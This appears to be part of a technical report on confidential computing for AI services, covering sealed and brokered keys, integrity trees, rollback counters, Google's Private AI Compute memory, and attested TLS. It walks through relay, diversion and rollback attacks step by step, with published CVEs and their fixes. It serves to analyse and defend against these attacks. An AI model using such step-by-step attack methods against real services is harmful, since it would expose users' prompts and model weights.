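A machine can also do without a broker. Sealing ties a key to one chip and one version of the software, typically by deriving it as

$$K = \text{KDF}(s, M)$$

where $s$ is a secret inside the chip, $M$ is the software's measurement and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns such inputs into a key. The same software on the same chip always gets the same key, and anything else gets a different one. On AMD SEV-SNP, a VM can ask the firmware for a key of this kind.

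| Event | Key from a broker | Key sealed to one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | The owner approves the new measurement | The new version can't derive the old key |
| Move to another machine | The new machine attests and gets the key | The new chip can't derive the key |
| Broker failure | Machines that restart can't open their data | No effect |
| Broken processor | A replacement attests and gets the key | The data is lost unless the key has a backup |

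Before an operator updates the software on a machine with a sealed key, the old version has to unlock the data and encrypt it for the new version. Intel's SGX also allows sealing to the publisher's signing key, so that any of the publisher's releases can open the data. This makes updates easy, but an operator could then start an old release with a known flaw, unless the key also depends on the version number. Brokers have a similar weakness, because a flawed version can still get the key if the owner approves the new measurement but forgets to withdraw the old one.

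Migration is simpler with a broker. In CVM-Store, a research storage system for confidential VMs, each VM generates a new key pair whenever it starts. The user checks the VM's attestation evidence, then encrypts the storage key with its new public key. Sommer and colleagues also call this sealing, but this report treats it as brokered release. A VM that has restarted or moved has to attest again, which took about 188 milliseconds in their tests.

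A broker failure is most harmful after a power cut, when every server restarts at once and requests its key. Servers that are already running keep the key in memory and continue to work. An owner can run several brokers, but each one is another place where someone could steal the keys. Alternatively, each server can seal a local copy of the key that the broker gave it and restart without the broker. The owner then can't cut off a server by changing the policy, because the server no longer needs the broker to get its key.

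### Who controls the broker

Whoever can edit the broker's policy can approve the measurement of their own software, start that software in a genuine TEE and receive the key. If the hospital in the example ran the broker, it could decrypt the company's weights this way, although a thief who took the disks could not.

Running the broker inside a confidential VM, as Confidential AI does, stops the machine's host from reading the keys but doesn't restrict the administrator who sets the policy. To restrict the administrator, the broker's measured software would have to enforce a rule about policy changes, such as requiring signatures from two companies.

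The company's broker protects the weights but not the hospital's patient data, because the company chooses which software gets the key, and that software also sees the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats the confidential model and confidential data as separate aspects of the problem. Before the hospital sends any records, it should check the VM's evidence itself, against reference values it has reason to trust.

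The protections for weights and for user queries share hardware. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, argues that a thief who wants weights encrypted this way has to break the same protections that guard users' queries. This gives a laboratory a selfish reason to maintain them, but one successful attack on the TEE could also expose both the weights and the queries.

### Checking 400 GB against one hash

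Encryption doesn't guarantee that the data is intact. AES-XTS, the usual way to encrypt disks, can't detect changes, so altered ciphertext decrypts to garbage without an error. A few garbled weights among billions might go unnoticed.

The VM could hash the whole file and compare the result with a measured value. Sommer and colleagues measured the common hash function SHA-256 at about 1 GB per second on their confidential VM, so hashing 400 GB would take almost seven minutes. If the VM had to read the file again, the host could also have changed it since the check. An integrity tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the VM check each piece of the file as it reads it.

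To build one, the owner divides the 400 GB into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), which gives 97,656,250 blocks, and computes a 32-byte hash of each. A block has room for 128 hashes, so the owner packs the hashes into blocks, hashes those blocks in turn, and repeats until a single block is left:

| Level | Hashes in this level | Blocks needed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97,656,250 | 762,940 | 3.1 GB |
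| 2 | 762,940 | 5,961 | 24 MB |
| 3 | 5,961 | 47 | 193 KB |
| 4 | 47 | 1 | 4 KB |

The hash of the last block is the root, which is 32 bytes long. The whole tree takes up about 3.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights.

When the VM reads a block of weights, it hashes the block and compares the result with the entry in level 1. It then hashes that level-1 block, compares it with the entry in level 2, and continues up to the root. This takes five hashes and four extra blocks, or fewer if the VM has already checked the upper levels and kept them in memory. If the operator changes one weight, the hash of its block changes, and so do the hashes above it, including the root.

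The hash tree can stay on the operator's disk because only its root hash needs protection. Linux's implementation, dm-verity, can take the root hash from the kernel's start-up options, which the VM's measurement can cover. A verifier that checks this single measurement then knows that the VM will reject any altered block of the 400 GB.

Larger pieces make the tree smaller. With pieces of 1 MiB, the lowest level shrinks to about 12 MB, but the VM has to read a full piece to check any part of it. This suits weights, which a server normally loads in long runs. CVM-Store builds its tree from the authentication tags that its encryption already produces, so it doesn't have to hash the data separately.

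The loading times below come from the read speeds that Sommer and colleagues measured inside a confidential VM with one fast drive.

| Method | Read speed | Time for 400 GB |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.6 GB/s | 61 seconds |
| Encryption without integrity (AES-XTS) | 4.1 GB/s | 98 seconds |
| Encryption with integrity (AEGIS-128) | 5.1 GB/s | 79 seconds |
| Integrity tree without encryption (dm-verity) | 2.5 GB/s | 158 seconds |
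| CVM-Store | 14.3 GB/s | 28 seconds |

CVM-Store is faster than even unprotected storage because it bypasses the operating system's storage code, which adds delays. It also decrypts data efficiently. A drive, like a GPU, exchanges data with the VM through a staging buffer, so the VM has to copy everything anyway, and CVM-Store decrypts the data during that copy while the drive fetches the next piece. Its figure comes from a separate test with large files. To use CVM-Store, developers have to replace ordinary file operations with calls to its library. Even the slowest method in the table adds less than two minutes to a start-up.

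This scheme works poorly for data that changes. Each time a program rewrites a block, it also has to rewrite a block in each of the four levels, and a crash partway through can leave a tree that no longer matches the data. Each change to the data also changes the root, so a root in the start-up measurement goes out of date, and the owner can't practically approve a new reference value each time a user sends a message. The VM could keep the latest root in its protected memory, but would lose it on restart. If it saved the root on the disk, the operator could later restore an old root together with the old data.

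### Old data that still decrypts

If the operator copies a VM's encrypted disk on Monday and restores the copy on Friday, the VM continues from Monday's state. It does not detect the rollback, because the key is right, every authentication tag is valid, and the hash tree matches the root stored beside it. A nonce in the attestation report does not help, because it shows only that the report is recent, not that the disk is current.

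In a rollback attack, the attacker restores an old copy of stored data, which could be a checkpoint with a known back door or a personal record that the user has since deleted. *SvTPM* (2019) describes how an attacker could use rollback against a virtual TPM, which locks after too many wrong passwords. The attacker restores the state from before the lock and keeps guessing. The attacker needs no exploit because restoring a snapshot is an ordinary cloud function. Customers use it to recover from mistakes, so *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) aims to make rollback secure and auditable instead of forbidding it.

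To prevent rollback of fixed weights, the owner only has to stop approving old measured roots, because an older version has a different root. For data that changes, the VM needs some trusted memory outside the disk to detect rollback.

### Trusted counters

A monotonic counter can only increase. The VM stores a version number $v$ inside each encrypted state it saves, and a trusted monotonic counter holds the latest version number $C$. On restart, the VM accepts the state only if $v = C$. On Friday, the disk from Monday might contain $v = 7$ while the counter is at 12, so the VM would reject the old state.

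If the VM advances the counter first and crashes before saving the new state, it rejects its own valid data, because the counter reads 13 and the newest state on the disk is 12. CVM-Store therefore saves the new state first and keeps the old one until the counter has advanced. After a crash, it discards any state newer than the counter, so it may lose the latest changes but does not accept a stale state.

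Intel's SGX once provided hardware counters, but they were slow. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports about 60 milliseconds per increment, and a test service using an emulated counter of that speed completed about 12 operations a second. The counters also wore out, and *CRISP* (2024) gives a limit of 1.05 million writes, which a service making 12 writes a second would reach in about a day.

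*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a way for programs to share one slow hardware counter. Programs send the latest root of their files to a central service whenever they synchronise or close a file, and only that service uses the counter. An operator then has to roll back the service's counter to roll back any program.

Confidential VMs have no such counter of their own, according to Sommer and colleagues, so they have to rely on something outside the machine.

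### Replicated state

ROTE, a research system from 2017, replaced the hardware counter with a group of machines that store one another's counters in protected memory. When a machine saves new state, it sends the new value to the group and waits for enough confirmations. After a restart, it retrieves the latest value from the group.

How many confirmations are enough depends on how many machines may fail. Suppose there are $n$ machines, of which up to $f$ may give false answers and up to $u$ may be unreachable. Each update and each query has to reach $q$ machines, and any two groups of that size share at least $2q - n$ members. At least one shared member has to be honest, so $2q - n \geq f + 1$. The system also has to work when $u$ machines are missing, so $q \leq n - u$. The smallest group that satisfies both has

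$$n = f + 2u + 1, \qquad q = f + u + 1$$

To tolerate one compromised machine and one unreachable machine, the group needs four members and three confirmations. *CRISP* lists four-server ROTE as taking 1 to 3 milliseconds per write with no limit on use, compared with 80 to 250 milliseconds for SGX's counters.

The counters exist only in memory, so an operator who can restart enough of the machines at once can erase the latest values. *Trust Management as a Service* therefore describes ROTE's protection as less robust than that of hardware counters. The machines should be in different places, preferably under different operators, although distance slows each confirmation.

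*Rollbaccine* (2025) intercepts a program's disk writes and copies them to other machines, so that a VM can restore the correct contents after a rollback. The program needs no changes, whereas a counter normally requires the developer to decide what to count and when.

Waiting for the counter adds proportionally less time when each update protects more data. CVM-Store groups changes into batches and advances its external counter once per batch, at intervals between 1 and 281 milliseconds in the tests. With its stricter setting, a crash loses at most one batch. Sommer and colleagues used it to save a 105 GB training checkpoint at about 6.5 GB per second, as fast as an ordinary unprotected file system, compared with 5.6 GB per second for Rollbaccine. The save took about 16 seconds, so waiting for even the longest counter interval would add less than 2%.

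CVM-Store performs worse with small records. In a test that imitated a mail server, it reached only 29% of the ordinary file system's speed. An assistant that saves a few sentences after each exchange has a workload more like the mail server's than the training run's.

Moving a VM can also break this protection, because a hardware counter stays with the old chip. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes carrying over the old value as an offset. If the counter stood at 40 on the old machine, the new machine starts its own at zero and adds 40 to every reading. If the offset doesn't load correctly, the program stops.

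### Google's memory for Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on private data. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that the service discards a user's data at the end of the session, so that an attacker who breaks in later can't reach past conversations. An assistant is less useful without a memory, however, and in September 2026 Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a plan for a persistent memory layer. Google presents its uses, such as continuing a conversation on another device, as possibilities, not current features.

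*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each user will have a separate encrypted database in Google's cloud, with keys that exist only on the user's devices. When a model needs the memory, the device opens an end-to-end encrypted channel to an isolated server environment that Google calls an enclave. The enclave decrypts the data in its protected memory, answers the request, saves any new context and encrypts the database again. Google says that nobody but the user, not even Google, will be able to read the stored data.

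The user's device acts as the key broker, so the server can open a database only while one of the user's devices takes part. This is an improvement over a broker that Google runs, because under this arrangement Google's staff could not approve a new program and have it decrypt everybody's memories overnight. It would also prevent an assistant from consulting the memory while all of the user's devices are off.

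The protection depends on how the device decides which servers to trust. In the 2025 design, Google's systems checked each server against internal reference values and gave approved servers a secret key. Devices connected to any server that could prove it had that key. If the memory layer relied on this alone, Google would still control access indirectly, because it could give the key to a different program. Pogorelec reports that devices will be able to verify the server software before sending personal data, and that Google has published a tamper-proof record of that software and the results of an independent audit. Like any transparency log, this record helps only if devices refuse to connect to servers whose software is missing from it.

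A flawed enclave could still leak a memory while the memory is decrypted, and a memory may contain years of conversations instead of one prompt. If the keys exist only on a user's phone and the phone breaks, the user loses the memory. A backup of the keys would prevent this, but if Google could open the backup, it could also read the memory.

Encryption also leaves some information visible. In CVM-Store, the host can see file sizes and when the VM reads each file. An operator who saw the same few records opened before each medical question might guess what they contain. *MemTrust* (2026), a research design for AI memory systems in TEEs, disguises these access patterns.

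Rollback is harder to prevent when a user has several devices. A phone could store the version number of the database and reject anything older. But if the user deleted a record on a laptop while the phone was off, and somebody at Google then restored the previous version of the database, the phone would accept it because that is the last version it received. The devices would have to exchange version numbers directly or use a counter that Google doesn't control.

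## Attested networking: channels, network devices and clusters

A confidential VM that holds the right weights still receives its prompts over a network that somebody else controls. "Attested networking" can mean that the client's encrypted channel ends inside an attested machine, that a network card or switch produces evidence about its own firmware, or that many servers share a protected fabric, which is a network that only attested machines can join. A user who sends a prompt mainly needs the attested channel. Attested devices and fabrics matter more when an operator spreads one model over several servers.

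### Where the connection ends

A client's prompt can go to the wrong machine even if the client verifies the TLS certificate for the service's domain and the evidence it fetches from the service passes the six checks in the earlier worked example. The certificate shows only that the other end of the connection holds the domain's private key, and the evidence shows only that a suitable VM exists somewhere. An operator could answer the connection on an ordinary server that has the certificate key, read the prompt, forward it to the real VM and return the VM's answer without the user noticing.

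*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome an endpoint-substitution relay. Access to the routing and to a certificate key can be enough to carry it out without breaking into the VM.

The client has to confirm that the key protecting its prompt belongs to the VM that the attestation evidence describes. This is harder in large services, which put gateways and load balancers in front of their VMs. If those machines forward the traffic without decrypting it, the TLS connection can end inside the VM. If a gateway decrypts the traffic, the client has to encrypt the prompt a second time, to a key that only the VM holds. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service use this second layer of encryption.

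### The TLS 1.3 handshake

TLS 1.3 sets up encryption before it establishes who is at the other end:

1. The client picks a secret number $x$ and sends a ClientHello message with a random value and the key share $g^x$.
2. The server picks a secret $y$ and replies with a ServerHello containing $g^y$. Both sides can now compute the shared secret $g^{xy}$, and they derive handshake keys from it.
3. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the conversation so far, and a Finished message that confirms the keys. The handshake keys encrypt all of these.
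4. The client checks them and sends its own Finished message. Both sides derive application keys, which will encrypt the prompt and the answer.

An eavesdropper sees $g^x$ and $g^y$ but can't compute $g^{xy}$ from them. The server uses the certificate's private key only for the signature in step 3, so someone who steals the key can't decrypt recorded conversations. They can, however, impersonate the server in new ones by choosing a new secret in place of $y$ and signing with the stolen key.

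### Attestation before, during and after the handshake

Designs for attested TLS differ in when the chip signs the evidence. In *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), Knauth, Steiner and colleagues had an SGX program generate its own TLS key, obtain evidence covering that key, and put the evidence in its certificate. The client can check the certificate locally, so attestation adds no messages to the handshake. One piece of evidence can serve many connections, but it contains no nonce from the client, so it may be out of date.

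Cocos AI, an open-source platform for confidential AI workloads, performed attestation during the TLS handshake. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes how its client generated a 64-byte nonce and sent it in the ClientHello field that normally names a website. The VM then generated a new key pair for that connection, put a hash of the public key and the nonce in its attestation report, and placed the report in its certificate. The VM in the worked example put the same two values in its report.

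A client that attests after the handshake completes an ordinary TLS connection first and then requests evidence through it.

| When the chip signs | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | One report serves many connections | Replay of old evidence, diversion |
| During the handshake | The client can refuse before the connection opens | Relay, diversion |
| After the handshake | The client can repeat the check without reconnecting | The application has to wait before sending data |

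### A relay attack

In a relay attack, the attacker presents a genuine VM's evidence for a connection that ends elsewhere. Suppose the evidence covers a nonce $n$ and the VM's public key $pk$, and the attacker has the matching private key.

| Step | From → to | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client → attacker | ClientHello with $n$ and $g^x$ |
| 2 | Attacker → genuine VM | A new ClientHello with the same $n$ |
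| 3 | Genuine VM → attacker | Certificate for $pk$, with evidence covering $n$ and $pk$ |
| 4 | Attacker → client | The attacker's own key share $g^a$, the VM's certificate and evidence, and a signature made with the stolen key |
| 5 | Client → attacker | The prompt, encrypted under keys derived from $g^{xa}$ |
| 6 | Attacker → genuine VM | The same prompt, on a separate connection |

The client confirms that the report is genuine, the measurement is correct, the nonce is its own and the public key matches the signature. But the evidence doesn't cover $g^a$, which determined who could read the prompt.

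If the evidence covers only the nonce, the attacker doesn't need the VM's key. The client will accept a certificate with the attacker's own public key unless it checks the certificate's owner in some other way.

### A diversion attack

In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the client to a different machine that produces acceptable evidence of its own. For example, a client trying to reach server A is sent to server B, which the attacker owns and which has a genuine TEE.

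| Step | From → to | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker → server B | The approved software, which B starts in its TEE |
| 2 | Client → attacker's router | ClientHello meant for A |
| 3 | Attacker's router → server B | The same ClientHello |
| 4 | Server B → client | B's own certificate and evidence |
| 5 | Client → server B | The prompt |
| 6 | Server B's memory → attacker | The prompt, through a physical attack on B |

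The evidence in step 4 accurately describes the machine at the other end, so tying it more closely to the connection would not help. The diversion does no harm if B is as well guarded as A, but it is dangerous if an attacker can open B's case and attach a device to its memory. To detect the diversion, the client needs to know which machine it wants, for example from a list of chip identifiers, a proof of who owns the machine, or a certificate key that only A holds.

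### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols, to analyse attestation during the handshake. The security conference ESORICS accepted the paper for September 2026. ProVerif usually treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable, gives the attacker full control of the network, and looks for any sequence of messages that violates a stated property. The researchers also let the attacker learn the VM's private TLS key.

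The property they tested concerns a piece of evidence $e$. If the VM produced $e$ in a session with secret $s_1$, and the client accepted $e$ in a session with secret $s_2$, then $s_1$ must equal $s_2$. In the relay above, the VM's session has a different secret from the client's, so the property fails. The researchers distinguish three binding levels, according to which secret has to match:

| Level | Secret that must match | What it depends on |
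|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret $g^{xy}$ | The two key shares |
| 2 | The client's handshake key | Also the rest of ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | The client's application key | Also everything up to the server's Finished message |

Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. Users need level 3, because the application key encrypts their prompts.

The seven candidates differ in what the VM puts in the field of the report that it can fill:

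| No. | Value in the report | Where designers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce | |
| 3 | An "early exporter", computed from ClientHello | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft |

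All seven failed because none of the values depends on $g^{xy}$. The nonces and the early exporter depend only on what the client sends, which an attacker can forward unchanged. The public key is the same in both connections if the attacker has the matching private key. Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledge that none of the four implementations examined, including their own, reached even level 1.

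A better value could reach level 2 during the handshake, but Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet consider level 3 out of reach. This is probably because the application key depends on every message up to the server's Finished, including the certificate that carries the evidence. The VM would need the key to produce the evidence, but couldn't compute the key until the evidence existed.

### Moving attestation after the handshake

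Once the handshake is over, the application keys exist and the evidence can depend on them. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*, proposes that the client send a nonce $n$ through the finished connection, and that the VM compute

$$K = \text{TLS-Exporter}(\text{label}, n), \qquad D = H(pk \,\|\, K)$$

and put $D$ in its report. The exporter is a standard TLS function that derives a value from a connection's own secrets, so both ends of one connection get the same $K$ and nobody else can compute it.

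An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the VM, each with a different secret. The VM computes $K$ from its connection to the attacker, but the client expects the value computed from its own connection, so the two don't match even if the attacker has stolen the certificate key. The VM also signs its reply with a long-term key from a secure hardware element, which helps the client recognise the specific server it meant to reach.

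The proposal uses an existing TLS extension for sending a certificate after the handshake, so the handshake stays the same. The client can ask for new evidence later on the same connection, which an agent with a long-running task might need. When Sardar presented the design in March 2026, formal analysis was still under way.

### How a private key could leak

The attack on binding 6, the most widely used of the seven, requires the attacker to have a private key that the VM should never release. Miladinovic and colleagues write that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, but there are several ways it could leave.

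If an operator creates the TLS key outside the VM and copies it in at start-up, someone outside has the key from the beginning. A flaw in the VM's software could also expose it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists physical access, side channels and transient-execution attacks as ways to extract the key. Transient-execution attacks exploit instructions that a processor runs speculatively and then discards.

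The key could also be guessable. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. Some builds of OpenSSL, a common TLS library, take their starting randomness from the processor. A VM cloned or restored from a snapshot might also repeat its random numbers, and therefore its keys. The draft identifies no attested TLS product that generated weak keys this way, but attestation could not rule it out, because the chip signs whatever the VM puts in the report without checking how the VM made the key.

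How much an attacker gains depends on how long the key lasts. If a fleet of servers shares one certificate key for a year, a leak from one server exposes connections to all of them, even after the operator has repaired the flaw. Cocos AI's VM made a new key for each connection, so an attacker would have to extract it during the handshake. Anybody who can read the VM's memory that quickly can probably read the prompt there too, and wouldn't need a relay. The main exception is a guessable key, which the attacker can compute without access to the VM.

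The choice of binding doesn't matter if an attacker can forge attestation reports, because the attacker can put any value in them, including the one a client expects after the handshake. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor forge valid reports or read a VM's memory.

So the leaked-key assumption is realistic for long-lived or shared keys, but much less so for a key that lasts one connection. Moving attestation to after the handshake is still worthwhile because it removes a dependence on that key and adds little overhead.

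### The advisories

CVE-2026-33697, published on 26 March 2026, covers the relay flaw in Cocos AI and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with scores of 5.9 or lower for several hardware attacks on TEEs, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, because the leaked key may itself come from a hardware attack.

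Their draft also lists 14 published entries, which describe fewer than 14 flaws. Three are records of the original Cocos AI flaw in different databases. Five describe missing session binding in five components from one company, Privasys. The entry with the highest score, 9.0–10.0, describes a serious problem, but not a relay attack. Deployment policies in Contrast, a system for running confidential containers, fail to detect some substituted software images.

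Cocos AI published two critical advisories in August. According to one, the verifier could accept evidence from AMD machines even if its report field was empty or missing. Such evidence isn't tied to any connection, so an attacker could relay it without stealing a key. Miladinovic and colleagues had already warned that Cocos AI turned off the TLS library's usual certificate check and relied on custom code, so a bug in that code could leave a connection unverified.

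### Replies and repairs

Cocos AI accepted the findings. Miladinovic and colleagues planned to reach level 2 first and later explore attestation after the handshake. Ultraviolet's *Release Notes* list CVE-2026-33697 as fixed in version 0.9.0, which came out the day after the CVE. In September, Privasys went further and moved to attestation after the handshake. The affected software included its version for confidential GPUs, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026).

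Sheffer, Mihalcea, Fossati and others proposed an IETF standard for attestation during the handshake, then withdrew it in July 2026. A successor draft changes the value in the report and adds a step after the handshake for repeated attestation. Sardar and colleagues object that the new value still contains no shared secret, and that the added step makes attestation during the handshake unnecessary.

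There is a practical argument for keeping both. If attestation happens only after the handshake, the connection opens before the client has checked it, and a carelessly written app could send its prompt too soon. If it happens during the handshake, the TLS library can refuse the connection without help from the app. The two camps also work together. Mihalcea and Sardar co-wrote *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (2026), which sets out what a standard should achieve.

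Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that the better bindings fail only under physical attack. If the evidence covers the server's public key, a relay attack requires a private key from inside the TEE. Sakurai excludes leaks through bugs in the workload, because a TEE's guarantees don't cover them. Known flaws in the TEE itself show up in attestation as an outdated version, and if a flaw is still unknown, the TEE has failed anyway. That leaves physical attacks, which a client can avoid by accepting only machines that a trustworthy organisation owns and guards.

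The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the exclusions are large. NEAR AI's intruder got in through a bug in the workload, and a leaked prompt harms the customer no matter who was responsible for the bug. Mior needed no physical access either, though a verifier can refuse vulnerable machines once a fix exists. One clear advantage of Sakurai's approach is that a proof of ownership also addresses diversion, which a better session binding cannot.

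OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that these versions accepted a valid attestation report from any machine with the right firmware and software. An attacker who extracted secrets from a TEE machine in their possession and intercepted the client's traffic could use a report from that machine to impersonate the real service. The advisory, scored 7.4, covers only versions before 1.16.0, so operators should run 1.16.0 or later.

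Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable in September. Both assessments may be right, because restricting which machines are accepted would keep out the attacker's own hardware but would not by itself tie the evidence to the session.

Their September draft also listed Meta's system as vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies it as Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. By then, Meta had changed its specification from the first binding, which used only the TLS nonce, to one that uses an attestation nonce with the server's public key. The new binding is an improvement because an attacker now needs the server's private key, but it still fails if that key leaks. The security firm Trail of Bits had audited Meta's earlier design without finding the relay. According to Miladinovic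 and colleagues, that audit did not use formal methods.

### TLSLatch

Gu, Chen and colleagues built TLSLatch for services that can't easily change their TLS software. It runs as a separate program on each side and ties the attestation evidence to the server's key share for the current connection, $Y = g^y$.

On the server, the program watches network traffic inside the confidential VM. When the VM sends a ServerHello, the program confirms that the message came from an active local connection and requests a report containing

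$$b = H(\text{server role},\ \text{group},\ Y)$$

where the group is the mathematical setting for the key exchange. The program never accepts a value of $Y$ that somebody hands to it, since an attacker could hand it their own.

On the client, the program lets the ClientHello through and holds back everything else. It computes $b$ from the ServerHello that the client received. If $b$ matches the value in a valid report, the program releases the held data and stops intervening, so later traffic travels as ordinary TLS. If not, it drops the data.

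An attacker with the stolen certificate key can choose a new key share, but then $b$ doesn't match. If the attacker instead copies the VM's $Y$ into the reply to the client, the report matches, but the attacker can't compute the session keys without $y$, so the handshake fails.

TLSLatch partly answers the claim by Sardar and colleagues that a binding must contain a shared secret. The key share is public, but it protects the prompt as long as the private half stays in the VM. However, TLSLatch relies on the VM's kernel, TLS library and watching program all behaving correctly. Its security argument is a written proof that assumes they do, rather than a ProVerif analysis.

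The team tested it on Hygon CSV, a Chinese confidential VM technology, with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. A 1 KB request took 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds longer than over plain TLS. A 64 MB transfer took only 0.4% to 4.6% longer, because almost all the extra time comes at the start of the connection.

Attestation slows busy servers more, because each new connection needs its own report, which takes about 3.4 milliseconds to generate. The test server levelled off at about 270 requests per second when every request opened a new connection. A batch mode, which attests many connections with one report, reached 2,894 per second, or 94% of the rate without attestation. However, it sends prompts before the connection is confirmed, so a client learns about an attack only after the attacker has the data. With one report every five seconds, the oldest connection in each batch waited 4.4 to 4.7 seconds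 on average for confirmation, depending on the client's operating system.

TLSLatch also requires clients to turn off session resumption and early data, two TLS features that speed up reconnecting, because neither is compatible with its check of a fresh key share. TLSLatch doesn't stop diversion, because an attacker's own machine running the approved software would produce a correct report about its own key share.

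### Connections inside a cluster

When two servers exchange prompts or weights, each has reason to check the other. Mutual attestation with TLSLatch took 8.9 milliseconds for a 1 KB exchange, compared with 6.1 when only the server attested and 2.2 without attestation. In a cluster of 16 servers, each would produce 15 reports to connect to all the others, which would take about 50 milliseconds. Servers usually keep these connections open for a long time, so the added time hardly matters.

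Keeping 16 verification policies consistent is harder. Contrast has a service called the Coordinator that takes over most of this work. According to the documentation from its developer, Edgeless Systems, the client obtains attestation results along with certificates for Contrast's own certificate authority, and can then authenticate the application over ordinary TLS. This saves a lot of checking, but it makes the Coordinator the most valuable target. An attacker who impersonated it with a relayed attestation report could persuade clients to trust a false certificate authority, and therefore any machine the attacker chose.

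Evidence about a calling program can be relayed too. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) attests the program that calls an SGX enclave, which the enclave's own evidence normally does not cover. It adds a second enclave from the same publisher, and the two enclaves can derive the same secret key only if they run on the same machine. The first can therefore use that key to reject evidence relayed from another computer. The design depends on a trusted operating system kernel, which limits its use against a hostile operator.

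### Direct transfers and split inference

AI clusters normally move data between servers with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads and writes memory without involving the CPU. NVIDIA's GPUDirect extends this to GPU memory. Data can then go from one GPU through two network cards to a GPU in another server, but confidential mode blocks this path.

The data instead goes from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second CPU, and then to the second GPU. RDMA software normally speeds up this route with pinned buffers, areas of memory that the operating system does not move. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential VMs on their B200 system did not support pinned buffers either, so the data has to use the slow encrypted channel over PCIe. If the VMs also encrypt the network connection, each block is encrypted and decrypted three times, once for each PCIe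 link and once for the network.

This is a particular problem for services that split inference into two stages. In the prefill stage, a GPU processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results, called the KV cache. In the decode stage, a GPU uses that cache to generate the answer one token at a time. The stages strain different parts of the hardware, so operators of large services often run them on separate servers and send the cache from one to the other. Because the cache is derived from the prompt, it needs the same protection.

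If a model stores 320 KB of cache for each token, a 32,000-token document produces a cache of about 10 GB. A network card rated at 400 gigabits per second could transfer it in about 0.2 seconds. Asad and Grunseid measured roughly 10 GB per second for encrypted PCIe. At that rate, the cache would take about one second to leave the first GPU and another to enter the second, unless the software overlaps the two steps. The user has to wait for the transfer before the second server can generate anything. These figures are a rough guide, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure split inference and describe it only as a harder integration problem.

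An operator can avoid the transfer by running both stages on the same server, but this uses the hardware less efficiently. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to restore direct transfers in the longer term, if the platform supports it for the GPU and the network card together.

### What attested cards and switches add

A network card can use SPDM to prove which firmware it runs. As with a drive, that evidence helps the operator more than the customer if the VMs encrypt their data before it reaches the card. A compromised card could read only ciphertext, though it could still drop packets or record which servers exchange data, how much and when.

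TDISP lets the card access a VM's private memory directly, which makes the card part of the trusted computing base and its evidence essential. TDISP protects data only on the path inside the server, so the card would have to encrypt the data again before sending it out, with keys tied to an attested card or VM at the other end. Otherwise anyone who tapped the cable could read it.

Most switches only forward packets, so the same reasoning applies to them as to a card that handles ciphertext. But some switches in AI clusters also process the data. With NVIDIA's SHARP, for example, switches add up partial results from many servers as the data passes through, which reduces traffic during training. They can't do this with ordinarily encrypted data, so a customer who distrusts the operator would have to attest the switches and give them keys, as with a GPU, or do without the feature.

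A protected fabric also needs a list of the servers that belong to a customer's job, because genuine firmware in every card and switch doesn't show which servers those are. Something the customer trusts has to keep the list, check each server's evidence before giving it the job's keys, and repeat the check whenever the operator replaces a failed machine during a training run. If all the servers share one key, they also have to change it when a machine leaves, or that machine could still decrypt traffic it intercepts.

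## How whole AI services combine the three

A prompt sent to a private AI service usually passes through several machines before it reaches the model. Attestation keeps the prompt private only if it covers every machine that handles the plaintext, including any that write logs or store conversations.

### One request, hop by hop

Google has described the path through its Private AI Compute service in some detail. In the November 2025 design, a request from a phone travels as follows:

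1. **Token.** The phone identifies itself to a separate server, which gives it an anonymous token. The token later proves to the service that the sender may use it, without revealing who the sender is.
2. **Relay.** The phone sends its encrypted request through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request, and Google's network sees only the relay's address.
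3. **Gateway.** Google's routing equipment forwards the ciphertext to a frontend server in an AMD confidential VM, where the encrypted channel ends. The frontend has to prove to the phone that it is an approved server before the phone sends any data.
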